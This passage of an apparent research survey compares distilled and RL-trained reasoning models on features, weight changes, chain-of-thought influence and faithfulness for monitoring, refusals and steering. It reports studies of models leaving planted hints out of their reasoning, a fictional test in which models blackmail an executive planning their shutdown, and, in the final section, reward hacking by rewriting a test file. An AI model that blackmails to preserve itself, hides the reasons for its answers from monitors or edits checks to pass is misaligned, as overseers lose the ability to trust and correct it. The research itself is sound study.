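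None of the three students gained a feature of its own. Across three million tokens of new text, every feature that fired at least ten times in one version of a student also fired in the other. Among frequently used features, 98.2%, 99.6% and 99.4% (in the order of the table) fired within 20% of their earlier rate. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly theirs, and the students acquired none of them.

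Features tied to words that direct the reasoning made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 features that changed most with the JustRL teacher. After training, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often, as did one for "So" and "Therefore", while a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. The teacher differed from the original student by similar amounts (34% less, 36% less and 52% more). The teacher's and student's next-token predictions also differed most at these words, so the training signal was strongest there.

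The JustRL result is the most informative of the three, because the student gained 15 points by using its existing features differently. Firing rates stayed stable, but about 12% of the active features changed on an average token. The R1-Distill-Qwen-7B result is much weaker evidence, because that training hardly changed the student's predictions and so left little chance of finding new features. The student and teacher had both learned from the same R1 text, which may be why the teacher had so little to correct.

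The evidence from weight changes is less clear. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further. SFT on fixed text left 27% of the weights visibly unchanged, RL left 78%, and on-policy distillation from the RL-trained model left 83%. RL also changed about 68% of the weights that on-policy distillation changed, compared with 22% expected by chance.

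On-policy distillation therefore looks like RL here, but the source of the text may not be the reason. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and found that on-policy distillation left 52% of weights unchanged, compared with 8% for SFT and 77% for RL. They measured changes from the base model for SFT and from the SFT checkpoint for the other two. The rank of the updates developed in much the same way when they switched to text that the current student had not written, but differently when they mixed in the RL objective. Piskorz and colleagues had also found that, at a fixed learning rate, the source of the text has little effect on how many weights change. Training on text the current student wrote may protect a model's abilities without determining the form of its weight updates.

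### How much depends on the distance from the teacher

SFT doesn't always add features. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 704 solutions written by an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base, as a warm-up before on-policy distillation from the same teacher. Although the teacher had written all of this fixed text, the warm-up produced no new features and passed on none of the teacher's. It did change how often existing features fired, partly in the same direction as on-policy distillation would have.

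Those changes seem to account for the warm-up's benefit. A student trained by on-policy distillation alone scored 18.6%, and one that had the warm-up first scored 21.9%. Adding the warm-up's feature changes to the first student's activations, without altering its weights, raised its score to 21.3%. Removing them from the second student lowered its score to 19.2%. When the researchers applied the changes to randomly reassigned features, the benefit disappeared. The differences are small, and their uncertainty ranges only just exclude zero.

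Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found many new features after SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B, a separate and stronger model. One explanation is that the teacher's solutions were unlike what the student would have written. Training on text similar to the student's own can only adjust its existing behavior, whereas training on very different text repeatedly pushes it toward tokens it would not have produced.

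*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some support for this at the level of single tokens. SFT data contain many more tokens than the model's own text to which the model gives a low probability while confidently predicting something else. R1's "Wait" would be such a token for a base model that was nearly certain to write "Therefore". After an experiment that left the most extreme of these tokens out of the loss, the researchers attributed most of the forgetting to them.

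Distance is a good explanation for forgetting, supported by experiments in which SFT on nearby text did as well as RL or better. It is still a guess for new features. Shi and colleagues trained on 47,000 problems, while the warm-up used 704 examples, and their crosscoder used the length penalty, which can make shared features look new. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. A decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on equal amounts of text from teachers at increasing distances, and examine them with the same kind of crosscoder.

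If distance does matter, R1-Distill models would be among the distilled models most likely to differ from an RL-trained model with the same base. Their teacher was many times their size and came from another developer, its output followed a style that its engineers had partly designed, and the students were trained on about 800,000 examples. A student trained on the output of an RL-trained copy of its own base could be a much closer match, although it is also a distilled model.

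### Models that are both

On-policy distillation is now common in leading models, which makes the labels "distilled" and "RL-trained" less useful. Yu, Ma and colleagues describe three uses. Alibaba used it to pass abilities from large Qwen3 models to small ones. GLM-5's developers used it to recover abilities that had declined over successive stages of training. The developers of Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and MiniCPM5, like those of DeepSeek-V4, used it to combine separate specialist models into the one they released. In another version, the same model acts as both teacher and student, and sees a correct solution only when it is the teacher.

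A model such as Kimi K3 is hard to place in the usual comparison between distilled and RL-trained models. Its final abilities come partly from imitating other models, as R1-Distill's do, but it generated the text for that stage itself, as an RL-trained model does. To judge whether a proxy suits it, a researcher needs to know whose text the model learned from at each stage, how much that text differed from what the model would have generated, and what training signal the model received.

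The answer can also depend on the finding. In the JustRL experiment, a researcher who studied the student before on-policy distillation would have found essentially the same features as afterwards, but would have overestimated how often the "Wait" feature fires. If larger models behave the same way, a merged model's features come mostly from its starting checkpoint, and researchers could learn a good deal about them from a proxy with similar pretraining and SFT. But this extrapolates a long way from students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 279 steps on mathematics alone.

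## Do the two kinds of model depend on their written reasoning in the same way?

A distilled model learns to imitate its teacher's written reasoning, but it may not rely on that reasoning the way an RL-trained model does. This matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

Influence and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Written reasoning has influence if it changes the answer, and it is faithful if it describes what determined the answer.

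Suppose a biology question comes with a note saying that a professor favours option C. In one run, the model starts undecided, writes four steps of biological reasoning that lead it to C, and never mentions the professor, although it would have argued for B without the note. Those steps influenced the answer but did not faithfully explain it. In another run, the note has already made the model 95% sure of C before it writes anything. It writes that it trusts the professor and answers C. This explanation is faithful, but writing it did not affect the answer. Monitoring a model through its reasoning requires that reasoning to be faithful, but editing the reasoning can control the model only if the reasoning influences the answer.

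### Does the reasoning change the answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured both properties in eight models. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-8B), and three were distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B). The paper classes the other two, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, as RL-trained, though Qwen3-32B is a mixed model and QwQ's training history is disputed. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, graduate-level science, story-based logic puzzles and the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

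The researchers asked each model for an answer before it reasoned and again after every step. They recorded its confidence in the answer it eventually gave:

$$c_i = P(A_f \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

Here x is the question, r_1 to r_i are the steps so far, and A_f is the final answer. A sequence such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 suggests that the reasoning led the model to its answer. If the sequence runs 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, the model had probably settled on the answer before it wrote anything.

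Distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for the RL-trained models and 25% for the instruction-tuned ones. When the RL-trained models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned ones to correct a mistake. Confidence rose clearly in the distilled models, often in a jump near the last step. It stayed mostly flat in the instruction-tuned models and in Qwen3-32B, and moved somewhat more in QwQ-32B.

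The 65% figure is probably inflated, because the distilled models' first answers were often no better than guesses. The table shows the percent accuracy of the four 32B models before and after reasoning.

| Model | Commonsense | LSAT logic games | LSAT reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 → 86 | 34 → 36 | 87 → 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 84 | 32 → 89 | 86 → 89 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 → 87 | 40 → 93 | 85 → 90 |
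| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19 → 86 | 37 → 80 | 86 → 86 |

The commonsense questions have five options, so 19% accuracy is about what guessing would give. A random first answer differs from the final one 80% of the time, regardless of the reasoning. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered LSAT reading questions immediately with 86% accuracy, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain its low score on everyday questions. More likely, it responded poorly to the request for an immediate answer. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, has a mode trained for answering directly.

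The low average for RL-trained models is also misleading, because both kinds of model depend heavily on their written reasoning when a problem is too hard to answer immediately. On the logic games, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 57 points, which is possible only if it changed at least 57% of the model's answers. The distilled model's score rose by 43 points.

### Removing one sentence at a time

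Basu and Chakraborty (2026) seem to conclude the opposite in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They tested 16 models and argue that only RL on reasoning makes a model depend on its written steps.

Their method deletes one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asks for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. The overall score is

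$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

The model labels matter more than the metric. Basu and Chakraborty call two of their models DeepSeek-R1, but their methods section identifies them as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had no RL. Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed its training. Basu and Chakraborty say they classed its reasoning mode as not RL-trained because of how it behaved, which makes their argument circular for Grok. They also class gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.5 as general-purpose models, although *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists both as RL-trained. Kimi K2.5 is in the same group, but according to Interconnects it had SFT and then RL.

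| Model | Label in the study | Training | Necessity, sentiment (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | RL | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | RL-trained | Distilled | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | RL-trained | Distilled | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | RL | 37.1 | 28.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | General-purpose | SFT, then RL | 16.5 | 1.4 |
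| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | RL | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Not RL-trained | Undisclosed | 1.4 | 15.7 |

Correcting the labels removes most of the conflict with Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Both studies find that R1-Distill models depend strongly on their written reasoning, and the models trained with RL range from almost no necessity to the highest necessity score in the study.

Even o4-mini's score is doubtful. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so random guessing would repeat the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%, meaning it supposedly repeated its answer only 1.6% of the time when shown the full film review and one sentence of its own reasoning. Shuffling the sentences also changed 91% of its answers, although it could still see the full review. These results would arise if the scoring program failed to read most of o4-mini's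 replies and counted each failure as a changed answer. An error in reading replies had already put Claude Opus's necessity on another task at 73%, which a correction lowered to 3.5%.

The distilled models also scored below the 50% expected from guessing on sentiment, with sufficiencies of 44% and 40%. Perhaps, as in the other study, they did badly because they had to answer without doing their own thinking first.

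Low necessity doesn't show that reasoning is useless, either. Suppose a model finds x = 12 by algebra and then confirms it by substitution. Deleting any one line leaves another route to 12, so necessity is zero even if the model takes its answer from the written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty reply that k independent routes limit necessity to 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on sentiment would imply at least 1,000 routes. But that inequality implies *at most* 1,000, and two routes can be enough to bring necessity to zero. Kimi K2.5's accuracy in mathematics was 94 points higher with written reasoning than without, yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

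Necessity also varied with the task: for the R1-Distill models, it was more than twice as high in mathematics as in sentiment analysis, where a single word in the review can determine the answer.

### What happens when RL follows distillation

A cleaner comparison is between a distilled model and the same model after further training with RL. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, a version of it further trained with RLVR.

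They took finished chains of thought written by R1 and Qwen3-32B, changed the conclusion, and had each model give a final answer. To change the conclusion, they either asserted a different option at the end or had GPT-4o-mini write an argument for it. In a separate test, they inserted a misleading step earlier in the chain, such as a restatement of the options with the letters shifted. A model passed this test if it corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. The MMLU questions here ask for facts about the world. All figures are percentages.

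| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the changed conclusion, GPQA | 40.8 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Answer follows the changed conclusion, MMLU | 81.8 | 49.6 | 13.4 |
| Model handles the inserted step consistently, GPQA | 57.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Model handles the inserted step consistently, MMLU | 68.0 | 68.2 | 65.6 |

RL made the final answer much less likely to follow an edited conclusion, but it hardly changed how one reasoning step depended on another. The first effect also appeared when the models worked from their own chains of thought.

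Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, found a similar effect using a different method. They fine-tuned a model to remember one wrong answer, and inserted into its reasoning a remark that a reliable expert favours a different wrong answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed the remark 37.8% of the time and the fine-tuned answer 38.1%. After GRPO on about 1,350 mathematics and logic questions, those figures fell to 25.9% and 26.2%.

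Their broader comparison of distilled and "RL-based" models is less useful. The RL-based group includes Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, neither of which had RL.

The two groups interpret the same kind of result in opposite ways. Xiong and colleagues consider a model less faithful to its reasoning if it ignores an edited conclusion, while Wang and colleagues think a model that ignores a planted remark relies on its reasoning more. Neither test can show which interpretation is right. If 3,000 tokens of reasoning support B and an inserted line then gives C as the answer, a model that answers B may be following the reasoning or ignoring the text altogether. A better test would be to rewrite the whole argument to support C.

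In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) come closer to that by starting the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. A model passes if the argument changes the position it takes in its later reasoning or answer, and if the model explains every switch of position. Adding RL after SFT lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo 3 7B. MiMo trained with RL alone scored 58.7%, close to its base model's 59.3%.

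Most failures across the models Han and colleagues tested were unexplained switches, in which a model continued from the flawed argument and then gave a different answer without mentioning any error. They suggest that RL permits this because the reward depends on the answer and not on whether the text leads to it. That would apply equally to RL without SFT, which barely changed the score, so something about the combination may matter. Released models don't all follow the pattern, either. Qwen3-32B, a mixed model, had the highest score of the twelve (73.3%), while the four R1-Distill models scored between 56% and 64% and the two gpt-oss models around 30%.

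### Heads that carry reasoning to the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how information from the written reasoning reaches the answer in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They measured how strongly each attention head attends to the reasoning while the model writes its final solution. The heads that attended to it most were mainly in the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16 of the Llama model's 32.

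Some of these heads follow the reasoning in order, attending to its start when the model begins writing its solution and moving through it as the model continues. They often stop near a "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it.

In one algebra problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote "C is 0" for no apparent reason and then dropped the constant −24. One of its attention heads attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently treated the constant as if it were the zero r³ term.

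Attention alone doesn't prove that a head matters, so the researchers also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon, and swapped the activation at the point where the reasoning states the number. The swap had an effect of up to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer flips completely. In the middle layers, the effect faded at the reasoning token just as it began to appear at the answer token, which suggests that information moves between the two tokens in those layers.

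The swap replaced whole activations rather than the output of particular heads, so it doesn't show that the heads Zhang and colleagues identified do the moving. Wang and colleagues patched individual heads in the same Llama model. The heads that best predicted whether a planted memory would win were in layers 12 to 16. Restoring the original activations of the top 5% of heads brought back the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

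Zhang and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalize to the full R1 or to OpenAI's o1. Their own results support this caution, since reasoning raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 points in the distilled models but only about 5 in R1, and R1 gained very little on general requests. R1's size may explain this, because a larger model can solve more problems without written reasoning.

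Distillation may pass on some of this attention pattern. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B student that, after training on a teacher's reasoning, paid more attention to the sentences its teacher attended to. But the teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so both models had learned by imitation. Researchers could next look for the same heads in Skywork-OR1-32B and its distilled starting model, and check whether they weaken as the answer stops following the edited conclusion.

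### Does the reasoning mention a planted hint?

Hint tests measure faithfulness more directly. Researchers add a hint pointing to a particular option, keep the cases where the model switches to that option, and count how often its reasoning gives the hint as the reason for the switch.

Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention such clues much more often than other models. They suggest that rule-based rewards encourage this. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran similar tests on both kinds of reasoning model, using as clues a professor's opinion and a hidden-looking answer field in the question's metadata. The scores below are the share of clue-driven answer changes in which the model acknowledged the clue, adjusted for random switching.

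| Model | Metadata, commonsense | Metadata, GPQA | Professor, commonsense | Professor, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

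R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was not itself trained with rewards, but it acknowledged hints far more often than the instruction-tuned model from the same family. A model can therefore learn to acknowledge hints by imitation, even if its teacher learned to do so from rewards.

The two kinds of model mentioned the professor about equally often. They differed in how often they mentioned the metadata, but size seems to matter about as much as training. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate was roughly midway between that of QwQ-32B and that of the 7B student, which almost never mentioned the metadata.

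Confidence measurements from these runs showed that written reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful, or the reverse. When the two smaller distilled models followed a hint without mentioning it, their confidence in the hinted answer rose as they reasoned, so the text influenced the answer even though it omitted the reason for it. In the RL-trained models, confidence in the hinted answer started high and stayed high, even when the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. Part of this contrast may come from the distilled models' poor first answers, because confidence that starts near chance has to rise.

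Young's test is larger, with 12 open reasoning models and six kinds of hint, but none of the models is purely distilled. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two models of the same size, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%. That 24.7-point gap is wider than the average difference of 13.5 points between QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the table above, so knowing that a model had RL does little to predict its score.

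The test design can matter even more. Young found that R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, whereas an earlier study found 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same R1 outputs in a second way gave 94.8%. Comparing a published score for a distilled model with one for an RL-trained model is therefore nearly meaningless unless both come from the same test.

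### What a monitoring result from a distilled model can say

A distilled model can show that a kind of failure is possible. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that both distilled and RL-trained models can omit a decisive hint from their reasoning, so this finding carries over well from one kind to the other. When the hint was the professor's opinion, even the rates were similar. The RL-trained models left it out about 60% of the time, and the distilled ones between 49% and 67%.

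Other rates measured on one kind of model don't apply to the other. QwQ-32B's output contained an admission of using leaked metadata in 72% of the commonsense cases, but someone who tested only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would conclude that a monitor almost never catches a model doing this.

Results from distilled models are likely to overstate how well editing an RL-trained model's reasoning can control its answers. Even if inserting a new conclusion into a distilled model's reasoning usually changes its answer, RL may remove much of that effect, as it did in Skywork-OR1-32B. Harder tasks are a better basis for generalizing about the reasoning's influence, because both kinds of model need written reasoning to answer them.

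A monitor also has to handle factual errors in the reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's solutions to medical exam questions. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of reasoning steps that another language model judged to contain factual errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found a smaller increase, from 27.4% to 40.7%. The study did not include an RL-trained model, so a monitor tuned on a distilled model's errors might encounter more or fewer of them in an RL-trained one.

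Researchers often don't need a proxy for tests like these. Hint tests require only a model's text, and Young ran them on the full R1 through a commercial service. Distilled models remain useful for studying attention heads and activations, but researchers can't use them to learn what reward pressure does to written reasoning, because rewards didn't directly shape these models' written reasoning.

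## Have findings from distilled models held up in RL-trained ones?

Researchers rarely repeat a measurement from a distilled model in an RL-trained one. Xiong and colleagues did so when they edited the conclusions of chains of thought, and the effect they saw in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was much weaker after further RL. The table lists five other findings that researchers have looked for in both kinds of model.

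| Finding in distilled models | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning affects whether the model refuses | gpt-oss-20b | Held |
| The first sentence often settles whether it refuses | gpt-oss-20b | Changed: the outcome forms gradually |
| Planning sentences have an unusually large effect | R1-0528 | Held in part, on a different task |
| Activations show whether an intermediate answer is right | QwQ-32B | Held |
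| Steering changes how the model reasons | R1 | Held, with a different procedure |

None of the comparison models, including R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), is a zero-RL model, so these comparisons show how well findings carry over to models that probably combine SFT with RL. They are weak evidence about what RL does by itself.

### Where the outcome of a refusal is settled

A chat model without written reasoning has to refuse or comply in the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model could decide anywhere in its chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where this happens, using 1,946 prompts that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and five replies from each chain. An automatic grader scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

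Suppose a prompt has two chains, and replies from one always score 0 while replies from the other always score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the replies but zero within each chain. The larger this drop, the more the outcome depends on which chain the model writes.

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all three distilled models and in gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, although it had little variation to begin with because it refused most prompts. The finding that written reasoning affects refusal therefore held in both kinds of model.

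The researchers then chose prompts for which different chains led to opposite outcomes, but each individual chain led consistently to one outcome. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation among the ten endings fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b it fell gradually over the whole chain.

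For one prompt about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Another opening scored 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model, so the match was only approximate. Still, the two models have different base models and the same teacher, R1, so they probably learned these associations from R1's text. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1 itself.

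They suggest that a model trained by imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but does less to determine the outcome. The contrast with gpt-oss-20b is weak support for this, because the sentence-by-sentence comparison covers only one model of each kind, and gpt-oss-20b is more than twice the size of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The explicit safety training of gpt-oss-20b could also explain the contrast, since a model that checks a request against a written policy would naturally take several sentences to reach an outcome, whether it learned to do so from rewards or from examples. Running the test on Olmo 3 before and after its RL stage would remove many of these differences between the models.

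### Which sentences change the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted their method from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who had used it to find the sentences that matter most in mathematical reasoning. The original study took ten problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence S in a solution, the model wrote 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, the researchers used only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of S is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

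$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

If the model gets a problem right 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, and its wrong answers are all the same, the importance is about 0.22.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, scored higher than sentences that calculated. In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In the thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, jumped. The calculations that followed mattered less because the plan had already made them likely.

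The same categories ranked highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but another result did not hold in both distilled models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences attended up to 1.8 times as much to the top-ranked sentences as the corresponding heads in its base model did. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no such difference from its base. A mismatch between a distilled model and an RL-trained one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two distilled models differ from each other.

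*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the resampling method to R1-0528 and three other large reasoning models. In the fictional scenario it used, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Planning sentences again had the largest effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003.

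This is only a partial replication. All categories of sentence had similar importance on a measure like the original one. Planning sentences stood out only after the researchers excluded continuations in which the removed idea came back later. The researchers also used different categories for this task, with none for backtracking, so they did not test that half of the original finding.

Their results also affect how to test whether a finding transfers. Inserting sentences that the model was unlikely to write had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. Inserting sentences that had the intended meaning and that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. So if a sentence from an R1 student had no effect in gpt-oss-20b, that might only be because gpt-oss-20b wouldn't have phrased it that way. Moving sentences between two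 students of R1, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

### Whether the activations show that an answer is right

A reasoning model often keeps checking its work after reaching an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the model's activations already indicate whether that answer is correct. They split chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" and recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each part. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from that activation whether the latest answer was right.

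They did this for five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. Every probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that were right. If a probe gives a group of answers an 80% chance of being right and 70% of them are, the error for that group is 0.10.

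| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MATH | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| AIME | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Neither model has consistently lower error, so this is one of the clearer cases of a finding that holds in both. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, did much worse than one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers suggest that SFT on long reasoning strengthens the signal. QwQ-32B may have had such SFT too, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL alone would do the same.

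The signal appeared in both kinds of model, but the researchers trained a separate probe for each model and did not test whether a probe from one worked on another. Even within R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics did little better than guessing on logic puzzles.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) extends the finding to factual questions. On a general-knowledge quiz, probes had calibration errors of 0.015 on Qwen3-14B and 0.023 on Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. When the models stated their confidence in words, the errors were 0.178 and 0.247.

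### Steering the full R1

The interpretability company Goodfire trained the first public sparse autoencoders on the 671-billion-parameter R1, one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Its report, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, describes features for behaviours such as backtracking, which researchers had also found in distilled models. Goodfire could also use features to steer R1. Strengthening a feature for answering quickly shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life, and steering with a feature for division changed how it handled the question "What is 1024 times 2?".

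But Goodfire's usual method, steering a model from the first token of its response, did not work when applied from the start of R1's chain of thought. Steering became effective only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that such openings were so common in the training text that R1 processes them as part of the prompt.

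This suggests an explanation for the refusal results. R1's students learned from text with the same kind of opening, and the opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested all began with "Okay, so". If the students also process the first sentence as part of the prompt, changing it slightly would be like changing the request itself. R1 should then show the same pattern, and the contrast with gpt-oss-20b would come from R1's style of text rather than from distillation itself. A simple way to test this would be to try the opening sentences on R1.

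Goodfire was also surprised that, when it steered R1 too strongly on some features, the model went back to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent at still higher strengths. Most models' output is instead dominated by the feature and then becomes incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning models detect and correct for disturbances to their activations. By contrast, when Troitskii and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B strongly, it often produced only "WaitWaitWait".

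This evidence doesn't yet establish a difference between the two kinds of model, because the features were different and Goodfire describes its observations as early and unsystematic. If the effect is real, though, an intervention that works on a distilled model could have no effect on R1 at the same strength.

### How QwQ-32B learns new meanings for words

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a model rearranges blocks by picking them up and stacking them. In the harder version, unrelated words replace the usual terms, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". The rules stay the same, but the model can no longer rely on what the words normally mean. The table shows results for three models on 300 puzzles. Each model is probably either the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base or a model trained from it.

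| Model | Solved, normal words (%) | Solved, replaced words (%) | Average tokens, replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21 | 0 | 1,390 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 | 16,186 |

The accuracy gap between the distilled model and QwQ-32B is fairly small on the normal version and large on the harder one. Its size may depend on the replacement words chosen, because QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of them.

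The researchers examined activations only in QwQ-32B and its base model. Every 200 tokens, they computed a vector for each action word by averaging the activations on that word and subtracting the average for all the actions. As QwQ-32B reasoned, its vector for "attack" became more similar to its vectors for other names of the same action. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. By then, the activations reflected what the action does in the puzzle more than what the word usually means.

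To test whether this helps, they took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the activations early in new attempts, at one part vector to two parts original activation. Accuracy rose, by up to ten points for some sets of words. Vectors averaged over all the sets worked best. Random vectors also helped when mixed in at the early layers, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading everyday meanings.

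The base model's activations changed in much the same way, but slightly more slowly, when it read the text that QwQ-32B had written. So the base model could already form new meanings, and QwQ-32B's training taught it to write text long enough to use that ability. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B probably has the same ability, though the study doesn't test this. Its chains averaged 8,500 tokens, past the point where QwQ-32B's vectors levelled off, so its low score is unlikely to be due only to having too little time to form the new meanings. It may have stopped too soon to use them, since QwQ-32B's successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

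The distilled model would also have been a poor choice for the original experiment. It solved only about 24 of the 300 puzzles, compared with about 105 for QwQ-32B, which would have left few successful solutions to extract vectors from.

### Gaming the grader

Some behaviours, such as reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task), arise because of the reward. A model trained only by imitation gets no reward, but it can learn reward hacking from a teacher that did it.

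*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown puzzle into a programming task with two files. The model writes its arithmetic expression in one file, and the other contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by rewriting the test. The reward depended only on whether the test passed, while the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right.

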